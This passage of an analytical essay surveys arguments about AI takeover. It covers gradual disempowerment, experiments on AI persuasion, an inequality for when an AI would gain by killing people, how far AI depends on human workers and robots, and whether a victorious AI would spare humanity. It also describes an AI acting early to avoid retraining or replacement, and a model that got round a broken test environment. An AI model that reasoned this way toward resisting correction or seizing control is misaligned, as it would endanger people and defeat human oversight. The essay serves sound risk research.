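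Their account begins with the economy. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Businesses mostly produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and human decisions will lose customers to companies that don't. Wages will then shrink, and businesses will have less reason to produce what people want.

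Governments would face similar pressure. A state that taxes the profits of AI has less need for educated, healthy and contented citizens. Officials might rely on AI to draft laws, run services and keep order, partly because rival states did. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government did. People might also get more of their news, entertainment and company from AI, which would weaken their influence over their own culture.

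Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might not be able to protect themselves by passing laws, because power in one area brings power in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough.

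"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of a growing economy but may be richer than ever, so it might feel like prosperity while it was happening. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and materials. This could kill people, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of machines that buy up the farmland.

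The argument explains well why institutions might stop serving people, but it gives no probability or date. Its comparison with oil states is suggestive but has exceptions such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That gives some hope that countries with strong institutions could keep them when they no longer depended on taxing wages. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If progress stalled, voters and legislators would have more time to respond.

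A gradual loss would also be reversible for a while. As long as human officials, soldiers and engineers carry out decisions, a new government can change course. Reversal becomes much harder once machines enforce the rules and nobody needs human cooperation. Of the four capacities, people would probably lose the power to withhold cooperation first, and would then have little force to get it back.

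### How well AI can persuade people

The Observatory suggests that an AI might also manipulate people's beliefs until they no longer wanted to resist. Experiments now provide good evidence on how persuasive AI is, but only for much smaller changes in belief.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a leading AI model or a person, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

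The human persuaders had a strong incentive to do well because the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the topics and were paid to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
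| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when a persuader told them something false.

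In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed the attitudes of 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

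This does not show that AI could persuade humanity to submit. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation with a stranger, and many people can change their minds about the policies they discussed with little consequence to themselves. Giving up self-government is a much bigger step. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people in daily life may not pay attention for 14 minutes, and that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

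The results matter more if people talk to the same few AI systems every day. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew the effect or make it grow. A ruler would need to persuade only enough people, such as officials and soldiers, to stop the rest from organising. But people who wanted to resist could use persuasive AI too, if they still had access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

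### Whether friendly AIs could restrain a hostile one

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence. He compares such an AI to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. North Korea might have ruled the world with them 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

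Barak concludes that the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to others. He divides the world's computing power into shares used for attack, defence and ordinary business. Policing and defence now have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI would make both sides more capable, but he thinks the world could stay about as safe as it is now if defenders kept a large enough lead. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing as many in small attacks.

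Barak accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. His conclusion therefore depends on many powerful AIs existing and most of them being on our side.

One commenter doubts that friendly AI systems could protect us even then. If AI squeezed a century of progress into five years, those systems would have to find a defence against each new weapon in time. With ten dangerous technologies and an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 60 percent. The commenter adds that some defences might exist in principle but be out of reach, as a defence against an asteroid would have been in 1825. Barak replies that he isn't promising safety, and that he has in mind a hostile AI as outmatched as North Korea is by the United States, rather than one as evenly matched as Russia.

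Another commenter argues that the friendly and hostile AIs may not be separate groups. Companies run many copies of the same model, so a flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them. Models from different companies might fail in different ways, which would help, but only if their training really differed.

Karnofsky and Barak both think the outcome depends on which side has more intelligence and resources. But Karnofsky assumes that the AIs join forces against people, while Barak assumes that most of them defend people. Evidence about whether different AI systems would cooperate against their developers would therefore do more to settle their dispute than another estimate of how many people a pandemic would kill.

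North Korea's regime can't conquer anyone, but about 26 million people have to live under it, and its weapons help deter other countries from removing it. A hostile AI that could never defeat humanity might similarly hold a territory and its inhabitants for a long time.

Some optimists argue more broadly from biology that species and groups with conflicting aims often cooperate, avoid one another or ignore one another, because fighting takes a lot of resources. Greater power would make it easier for an AI to destroy us, but also easier to avoid us or work with us. This is a fair reason not to treat extermination as the default. It is a weaker reason to expect humans to keep control, because an AI could ignore us and still determine what happens to our environment, as humans do to plankton when they change the sea.

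### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in a comment on Soares's post that one important motive for an AI to kill people, protecting itself from them, may weaken as the AI becomes more powerful. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, because it couldn't otherwise be sure that people were no longer a threat. A very powerful AI could make itself safe from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources, so killing people would add almost nothing to its security.

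Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar view in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people, because it would have a harder time making success very likely without doing so. An AI that had won only partial control might also kill people to keep it. If many AIs made separate takeover attempts, it would be more likely that at least one of them would benefit from mass death.

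Soares thinks even a superintelligence would have this motive, because killing people would be easier than building a monitoring system that could reliably stop them from ever creating a rival. A commenter replies that giving every person several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

A weaker AI also has reasons not to kill. It may still need people to run power stations and repair machines. Greenblatt himself notes that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Killing can also create enemies. Some people in Soviet Ukraine welcomed the German army in 1941, but its massacres and forced labour drove many Ukrainians to resist. The method that worked at Rotterdam also requires restraint, because people have no reason to surrender to someone who will kill them anyway.

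A simple comparison brings these considerations together. Let r be the chance that people will overthrow the AI if it spares them, and k the chance that it will lose power if it tries to kill them. Let c be the value of the labour and allies it would lose, as a share of the value it places on holding power. Killing people for the sake of security then pays only if

r > k + c

People pose a large threat to a very weak AI, but its attack would almost certainly fail. The chance of failure, k, is therefore close to one, and the AI does better by not trying to kill them. People pose almost no threat to a very powerful AI, so r is close to zero and even a small loss from killing them, c, outweighs the benefit. The danger is greatest when the AI's power is between these extremes. With invented figures, if r is 30 percent, k is 10 percent and c is 5 percent, the AI does better by killing people.

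So the claim that weaker AIs have more reason to kill is most convincing for systems strong enough to have a real chance of winning. The claim also covers only killing for security. A very powerful AI might still kill people for other reasons, such as to use the resources they live on. And an AI might misjudge its strength and start a war it had no good reason to fight.

The inequality also applies to human rulers. A small group with an obedient AI but few reliable machines might fear the population it had disarmed, while a more secure group could be lenient at less risk.

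### Remote survivors

People on a distant island would have hardly any of the four capacities. They would have no weapons that mattered, supply nothing the ruler needed and be unable to make a computer chip. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, the forecasters who think an AI might leave such people alone add the condition that the survivors must not start rebuilding civilisation.

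Survivors who are safe only while a ruler is indifferent to them are in a very different position from people who have escaped. They can still reorganise, but doing so could end that indifference. The ruler would have plenty of time to react, since so small a population would need centuries to grow large.

How much rebuilding a ruler would tolerate depends on its strength. A ruler still vulnerable to revolt might destroy the first radio mast, while a secure one might allow farms, towns, trade and hospitals and forbid only advanced weapons and computers. The islanders' descendants could then live well for thousands of years without ever being able to challenge it.

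## Whether an AI could do without people

Remote islanders might supply nothing that a ruling AI needs, but today's AI systems couldn't run for long without the people who operate power stations, factories and ports. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that both sides can lose a conflict and concludes that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, uses "TAI" for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole world. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause extinction and imagines everyone on Earth dropping dead at the same moment.

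For the same reason, RAND's researchers listed the ability to operate without human maintenance among the things an AI would need to cause extinction. How much this protects people depends on how long AI will need them and how many it will need.

### What AI systems depend on

Electricity is an AI's most urgent need, and one that humans can live without. People run the power stations, deliver fuel to many of them and repair the lines, and other people make the spare parts.

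GPUs, the chips that run most large AI systems, last longer, about five to seven years according to AI Impacts. Replacing them involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step. Their engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship, so an AI couldn't learn how to do it just by reading. An article from CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, describes Taiwan as a single point of failure for the entire field of AI.

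In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long this dependence will last. Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, works at METR, which tests AI systems. Lee imagines that every employee of the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

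Keeping existing computers running takes much less than making new ones.

| Need | To keep existing computers running | To make new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel or sunlight, and repairs to plants and lines | New power stations as the system grows |
| Chips | A stock of spares | Mines, very pure materials, specialised machines and chip factories |
| Transport | Moving fuel and spare parts | Moving materials and machines between continents |
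| Repair | Work inside data centres and power plants | Work in every mine and factory, and on the robots themselves |

Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee doesn't dispute this guess, but Cotra says she would like someone to map the whole production chain and count how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

### Living off a stock of hardware

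An AI might not need new chips right away. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggests that it could have enough automated industry to spend years learning how to repair and expand that industry. Another complains that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions.

A simple calculation supports these readers. If chips fail at random after an average of L years, the number still working after t years, from a starting stock of N, is

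working chips = N × e^(−t/L)

If an AI had a million chips that failed at random, with an average life of six years, about 189,000 would still work after ten years, 36,000 after twenty and 1,300 after forty. An AI that could get by on a thousand chips could therefore keep running for about four decades, and would need only a small fraction of the original power supply. If the chips instead wore out at a similar age, nearly all of them could fail within a decade, unless the AI had kept some switched off.

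A stock of hardware would keep an AI running for a while, but this would help only if the AI already had capable robots or people working for it. They would have to replace failed pumps, reconnect cables and eventually build a chip factory. An AI with a thousand chips would also have far less capacity for research than one with a million.

### Keeping some people at work

An AI that needed human workers would not need everyone. If it needed 50 million, about 0.6 percent of humanity, it would have a reason to avoid human extinction but not necessarily to avoid killing billions.

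Mass death would make it hard to keep the right people alive, though. Suppose that chip production has 100 essential steps, that ten people understand each one, and that deaths are random. If half of them die, the chance that every step still has at least one expert is about 91 percent. If 90 percent die, it is practically zero. These numbers are invented, and survivors could relearn some steps, but the example shows how a pandemic could leave hundreds of millions of people alive and still end chip production. The AI would have to protect its workers, and the people who feed and care for them, in advance.

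AI Impacts thinks an AI would find it much harder to win over all the workers it needed, spread across the world, than to persuade a small group of its choosing. This argument is strong while an AI would need tens of millions of workers. Cotra warns that if it needed only thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

Those people might not need much training. Lee accepts that an AI could one day run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He also doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, because the work is spread across many places. If an AI needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine to do whatever the machines can't.

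### Waiting for robots

An AI could also wait until machines had taken over the work. Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that such scenarios depend mainly on robots. Without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule over living people. But to rule a world without people, it would need machines that could do everything people now do for it.

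Turchin thinks an AI would be most vulnerable while it was building these machines, because other countries might notice and attack. He guesses that construction might take about a year and that chip factories would be the hardest part. A year seems very optimistic, since an ordinary chip factory usually takes several years to build even with the whole world economy supplying it.

AI Impacts argues that a careful AI would want to test whether it could make chips and maintain a power grid before killing the people who do this now, and that those tests would be much easier to notice than a hidden change in its goals.

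People may build the robots themselves, which weakens both arguments. Companies already want to automate mines, warehouses and chip factories because they expect it to be profitable. An AI wouldn't have to hide a fully automated chip factory if its owners had asked for one. Observers would see the tests AI Impacts describes but would probably take them for ordinary business.

Waiting has risks for the AI too. Its developers might discover its goals and retrain it, or they might replace it with a newer model. A rival AI might also gain power first. An AI that expected any of these might act before it was ready.

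### What robots could do in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than in 2024. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025. The world average is now about one robot for every 66 manufacturing employees. South Korea, the most automated country, has about one for every nine.

These figures are weak evidence of independence from people, because the federation's definition of an industrial robot only requires that it be automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to move in at least three axes. Most such machines repeat fixed routines, such as welding the same joint on thousands of cars. *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review by the research institute Epoch AI, looked instead at robots that perceive their surroundings and make their own decisions. Of the 14 tasks it assessed, robots were doing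 only four in the real world, two of them in limited pilots. Moving around is the most mature ability, and thousands of self-driving lorries already work in mines with little supervision. Robots can also pick varied items in warehouses designed around them.

Most other robotic handling and assembly is still confined to the laboratory. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, and the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture needed a person to drive the screws. Epoch AI sees the main obstacle as poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle with new objects and places without extensive retraining. This is a serious obstacle to self-sufficiency, since a machine maintaining a power grid without people would keep encountering unfamiliar faults.

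Robots' results outside polished demonstrations vary widely. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoid robots that loaded parts in a Chinese factory for a year. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* reports a two-week trial in which a humanoid moved containers in one of the company's German factories. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its machines on whole household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes.

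| Task | Success rate | Speed | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human for one leading system | Interviews with roboticists and deployment data, in Epoch AI |
| Loading parts in a Chinese factory | Above 98% | 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker | Factory trial, in City News Service |
| Moving containers in a German factory | Above 90% | 60 an hour | Siemens |
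| Household tasks in unfamiliar homes | 56% | Not given | Figure, in Salvador |

Only the first row comes from independent research. The Chinese robots had run for about 1,000 hours and handled 60,000 parts. At their usual speed, handling that many takes about 600 to 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably a total for the whole group. That would be only about 80 hours per robot in a year.

Even the better rates depend on having people nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory with 99 percent reliability would be down for about five hours a month, and that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. A robot that completes each step with 99 percent reliability would finish a 100-step job without a failure only 37 percent of the time. A person usually sorts out the failure, but without people another robot would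 have to do it.

Data centres are the most relevant test because robots there would maintain the AI's own hardware. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on cabling work in Iowa since June 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, the robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. The head of one robotics company told WIRED that the field had produced many pilot projects "but no provable working solution".

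Researchers are making progress on parts of the problem. Microsoft's *CRAFT* project, which is working towards data centres that maintain themselves, had a robot remove and replace every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips. The team reports a high success rate but gives no figure in its summary. It says the work is difficult because cables overlap, bend and hide the parts behind them, and a robot has to push them aside without damaging them.

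Robot numbers are growing fast from a low base. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Individual customers are still cautious. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year plan to put humanoids in a logistics company's warehouses, which will go ahead only if trials succeed.

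### How long people will be needed

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone in January 2026 that she calls a "self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with their robots, factories and power supply, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. The machines must already be in place, so having the necessary skills isn't enough. She thinks this milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years, and possibly within five.

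Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early success suggested, and he expects repair costs to slow the spread of humanoid robots too. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire someone for the rest, because that will be cheaper than building a machine that can do everything.

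Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so rapid progress in AI could make existing machines much more useful. She expects developers to train AI on chip workers' undocumented skills because doing so would be profitable, and future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She also thinks a far more intelligent AI might skip conventional robots and develop tiny self-copying machines inspired by biology. Nobody has shown that this is feasible, and Lee expects such technology to take decades.

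The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is far from self-sufficient now, but it can't settle which of them is right about the next decade. If production of humanoid robots reached 50,000 in 2026 and then doubled every year, annual output would pass 100 million in 2037. That would be plenty of robots, but Lee objects that they might keep breaking down.

### When killing people would stop being self-defeating

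The inequality from the previous section, r > k + c, helps show why timing matters. While the AI can't survive without people, it would lose almost everything by killing nearly all of them. Its loss of labour and allies, c, would then be close to one, so killing on that scale would be self-defeating.

As machines take over the work, c falls. Once c reaches 5 percent, as in the earlier example, an AI that people still have a 30 percent chance of overthrowing does better by killing them. The dangerous period is when an AI can survive without most people but people could still overthrow it.

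But the AI might become secure before it could do without people. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and Turchin also thinks an AI could rule without robots. If the chance of being overthrown, r, had already fallen to 2 percent while c was still 60 percent, killing people would make no sense. By the time robots had replaced people, the AI would have little to fear from them, though it might still have other reasons to kill them.

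So the dangerous period is possible but not inevitable. The best-supported part of the argument is that AI will go through a stage of partial independence, because automation usually advances one task at a time. Cotra expects an "ambiguous period" in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining workers are. It is much less certain that an AI with hostile goals would exist at that stage, still be vulnerable to people, and be confident enough to act.

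Uncertainty about whether an AI could do without people could restrain it, since killing the last chip engineers would be a gamble if it had never run a factory without them. It could also mislead people into thinking they were still indispensable. Nobody can say how long this uncertainty would last, but it could be years if automation is gradual, or a very short time if there is a sudden breakthrough.

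### Attackers who don't need to survive

All of this assumes that the AI wants to keep existing and understands what it depends on. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, and that one without such goals would have less reason to seek power. But it accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with humanity, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims.

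An AI could also cut itself off by mistake from people it still needs. One reader of the post imagines a fairly weak system that seizes computers, communications and power supplies without thinking through the consequences. Later it needs maintenance and can't reach anyone to do it. The reader compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and thinks it might become possible sooner than a competent takeover.

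An AI's need for human workers gives no protection against a small group of people who want mass death and are willing to die themselves. They don't need the power grid to outlast them, and an AI that obeys them would help whether or not it could survive the result. Such a group could therefore act long before anyone had automated a chip factory. A group that planned to rule afterwards would need workers or robots, just as an AI would.

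## What would happen to people after an AI takeover

An AI with robots for every job would no longer need people, and if it held power securely, it would have little reason to fear them. It might still cause human extinction without attacking anyone, because its industry could make Earth uninhabitable. Islands and other refuges would not protect people from changes that affected the whole planet.

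Writers who disagree about what would happen to people after an AI takeover assume that the takeover has already succeeded. They disagree about whether the AIs would keep anyone alive.

### How industry could make Earth uninhabitable

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the heat from our machines barely affects the climate, far less than the greenhouse gases from our fuel do. The heat would have a much larger effect if an AI built fusion plants on a vast scale.

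Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. It currently radiates as if it were at about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. If industry adds heat equal to a share x of the absorbed sunlight, that temperature rises to

T = 255 × (1 + x)^(1/4)

and the ground warms by roughly the same number of degrees.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Warming | Time to get there if energy use doubled every year |
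|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 0.6 °C | 6 years |
| 10% | 600 times | 6 °C | 9 years |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 48 °C | 13 years |

The yearly doubling is invented, and the formula leaves out changes in cloud, ice and water vapour, which would probably add to the warming. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, a 600-fold increase would take more than three centuries, and people would have good reason to stop before then. An AI that did not need a habitable planet could keep building until the heat damaged its machines.

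In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt adds that an AI might take apart living things, or eventually the planet itself, for energy and materials. Nobody can do anything like this today, so the argument depends on a superintelligence learning how.

### Soares's case, and the book that followed

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Many readers expect such an AI to leave us alone because the rest of the solar system has far more energy than Earth, but Soares replies that it could use both. If living things contain more energy than it takes to collect them, the AI gains by using them too. It could also kill everyone without touching Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, Earth would freeze.

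Other readers hope that people could trade with the AI. Soares thinks a capable enough AI could turn the matter people are made of into a better trading partner. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and he points out that the horses we no longer need for work survive because some people like having them.

Soares thinks people would survive only if the AI cared about them, and that making a very capable AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving alignment, or getting an AI to want what its developers intend. But he doesn't argue for that in the post, and when commenters press him on it, he repeats that he is only explaining what an indifferent AI would do. The post therefore makes a good case that an indifferent AI would be dangerous, but gives little reason to think an AI would be indifferent.

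Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, made the case more fully in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their argument that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroyed us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

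Soares's earlier argument depends on the second premise. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, the book's fictional AI, Sable, builds fusion plants until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, describes two other endings from the book, in which an AI boils away the oceans by using them as coolant or leaves Earth in darkness by building around the Sun. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

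Yudkowsky and Soares make two central points in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their book's online supplement. They argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. The first point is hard to dispute if the AI is as capable as they suppose, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

### Why a large universe is no comfort

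In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's light. An AI that built a Dyson sphere would give up that share of the Sun's energy if it left a gap to keep Earth lit. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but wouldn't pay for something he didn't want, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to refuse Earth sunlight for the same reason.

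Yudkowsky also rejects the common argument that comparative advantage would give a superintelligence a reason to trade with people. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. It implies that trading can be better than producing alone, but not that trading is better than taking the other side's land. A superintelligence could probably get more by using Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange for it.

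An AI that did not pursue its goals very hard might use only a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at building such an AI, because one that tries harder makes more money. His example comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. The model had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, restarted the program and made it output the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but persisting at an assigned task is very different from seeking all of the Sun's energy.

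Greenblatt accepts that some AIs might not want rapid growth. But he argues that this gives limited protection if there are several AIs, because only one of them needs to want rapid growth for it to happen, unless the others agree to stop that AI or fight it.

### What it would cost to spare people

In the best-known reply to Soares, a comment on the post, Paul Christiano also starts from how few resources an AI would need to spare people. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. The main disadvantage of sparing people would be delay, because the AI would have to slow its industry enough to keep Earth livable. He expects a delay closer to a month than to a year.

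Greenblatt similarly thinks an AI could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then build them and move people in before continuing to grow. This would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving Earth intact and growing in space instead would probably also delay it by less than a year. He estimates that either delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

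That figure is plausible if the AI is patient and plans to spread through space. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft could never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light year closer, so the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year.

Even a very small concern for people could therefore be enough for an AI to spare them. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and notes that societies willingly spend far more than that on many things, including protecting the environment and honouring gods that many people doubt exist. An AI with similarly varied preferences might use a small share of its resources to keep people alive.

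Greenblatt notes that even an AI that cared slightly about people could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while they lived in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and keep digital copies, which he counts as death unless the people consented or would accept it on reflection.

### Where the concern might come from

Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Preferences tend to form messily, and he knows of no convincing theory of AI psychology that rules out slight concern. AIs also learn from a great deal of human writing, and developers train them to treat people well. Any such concern might not last as the AI became more capable, but given these reasons to expect some, complete indifference is a strong prediction that needs its own evidence.

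The AI might also spare people because somebody else would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who cared about humanity and would give it something in return for keeping us alive. Some writers also suggest "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. An AI might also spare people in case it was living in a simulation whose makers would reward kindness. Greenblatt says that his belief that an AI would have slight concern for people rests perhaps 60 percent on all these kinds of trade and 40 percent on the AI's own wishes.

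The part about trade is much more speculative, because we have no evidence that such aliens exist and the AI would have to find the reasoning persuasive. Soares accepts that an AI might scan people's brains and sell the copies to aliens, but he thinks most people who ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone have something quite different in mind.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's other preferences would mix with any concern it had for people and change that concern. Human conservationists, for instance, might edit painful parasites out of nature if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might want to edit people too.

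Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that most ways an AI could care about people wouldn't give them a good future. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might impose the values of the 2020s forever, keep people apart so that they couldn't kill each other, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for them instead. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

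This argument gives more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive. In several of their examples, people live on for a very long time in bad or stunted conditions. Those outcomes would be permanent disempowerment and probably existential catastrophes, but not extinction.

### When slight concern would not be enough

An impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month. Greenblatt's calculation depends on the AI valuing the distant future almost as much as the present. If it mainly wanted results this year, a month's delay would make it lose a twelfth of what it wanted, rather than a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because such an AI would care less about rewards it had to wait for and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

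Competition could have the same effect on a patient AI. Suppose several AIs are racing to build industry, and each one's industry doubles every two months. If one AI paused for a month to protect people, its industry would end up about 29 percent smaller than it would have been, and its rivals might use their lead to take the rest. None would fall behind if they all paused together, so the danger depends on whether they could agree to do that and trust each other to keep the agreement.

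Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, one of the main reasons to expect mass death is weaker, but he still expects people to die because the winning AI wouldn't care about them.

An AI might also care slightly about people and never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when they would take little effort. He thinks an AI running a vast building programme might do better, but it could still make an irreversible mistake.

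Finally, the AI might not care about people at all and have no reason from anyone else to hold back. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would then die, but he thinks this scenario is much less likely than Soares does.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives numbers for all this, but he calls his notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing how his argument fits together. All of them apply only if an AI takeover has happened. If the chance of a takeover were a hypothetical 10 percent, a 25 percent chance of extinction after one would add 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk of extinction.

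He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. But he also counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into very different people or in a way they would consider as bad as death. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if an AI rewired everyone's brains to approve of it, even if they were all still alive.

He starts with industrial expansion. He guesses an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for one of the reasons above. People then get through the expansion in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent of cases, which he rounds to 70. He also sees about a 30 percent chance that the motive is much stronger, which lowers the chance that it isn't enough from 20 to 15 percent and raises the result to 72 percent. The possibility that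 the AI doesn't want to expand quickly adds a little more. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15 percent, but doesn't show how he gets that from the 25 percent.

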